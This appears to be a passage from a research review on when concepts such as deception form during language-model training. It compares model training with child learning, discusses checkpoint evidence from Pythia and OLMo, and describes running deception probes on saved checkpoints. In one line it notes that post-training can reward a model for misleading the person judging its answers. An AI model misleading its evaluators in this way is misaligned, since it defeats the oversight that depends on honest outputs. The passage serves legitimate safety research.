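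Frank found that word learning speeds up in children but not in language models, which is another objection. Differences in measurement probably exaggerate the gap, but the finding is still evidence against assuming that a model's early concepts will help it learn later ones faster. Kendiukhov describes research in which models integrated new facts more efficiently when the facts were related to what they already knew. This suggests that earlier learning helps to a limited extent, but it doesn't show that learning speeds up in general.

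Language models' lack of a body and shared goals is a harder objection to answer, especially for deception. A child learns about lying partly by wanting something, misleading a parent and getting caught. In pre-training, a model only predicts text about such events. Post-training can reward a model for misleading the person judging its answer, which is somewhat closer to the child's situation, but nobody has shown that this produces a childlike concept of lying. The comparison with children is therefore much more useful for designing tests than for predicting the results.

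### What the open models leave out

Most of the evidence comes from open models with about 0.1 to 8 billion weights, and much of it from two families, Pythia and OLMo. Larger models tend to acquire skills earlier and more consistently, so the order of acquisition found in small models may carry over to larger ones better than the timing. But if a concept never forms in a small model, researchers can't use that model to study when it forms. The training text is mostly English, and few studies follow a concept from the start of pre-training to the finished assistant.

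The public checkpoints are also often too far apart. In all five Pythia series that Howe examined, the ability to continue repeated sequences appeared between the same two checkpoints, so the checkpoints couldn't show whether one run was slightly ahead of another. Developers of larger models could save more checkpoints during the first few thousand steps, when many concepts first become readable.

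Biderman and colleagues argue that AI research relies too much on correcting models after training and should study how unwanted behaviour develops. They set three increasingly difficult goals: predict a property from early in training, intervene when training is going wrong, and design training that reliably produces the property. Researchers can already predict a model's overall error fairly well from its size and the computing power used to train it, but they can't yet reliably reach even the first goal for a concept like deception.

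Biderman and colleagues' review of memorisation reports that a model's partly trained checkpoints were better than smaller, fully trained models for predicting which passages it would end up memorising. If the same is true of concepts, a developer could better predict which ones will be stable and legible from early checkpoints of the current run than from a smaller, fully trained model.

Biderman and colleagues discuss the objection that developers need safeguards now and can't wait for a theory of training. They accept that short-term fixes are often necessary, and want research on training to supplement them. The two are easy to combine for monitoring, because a developer who already runs a deception probe on the finished assistant can run the same probe on the saved checkpoints to find out how long the probe's direction has been reliable.
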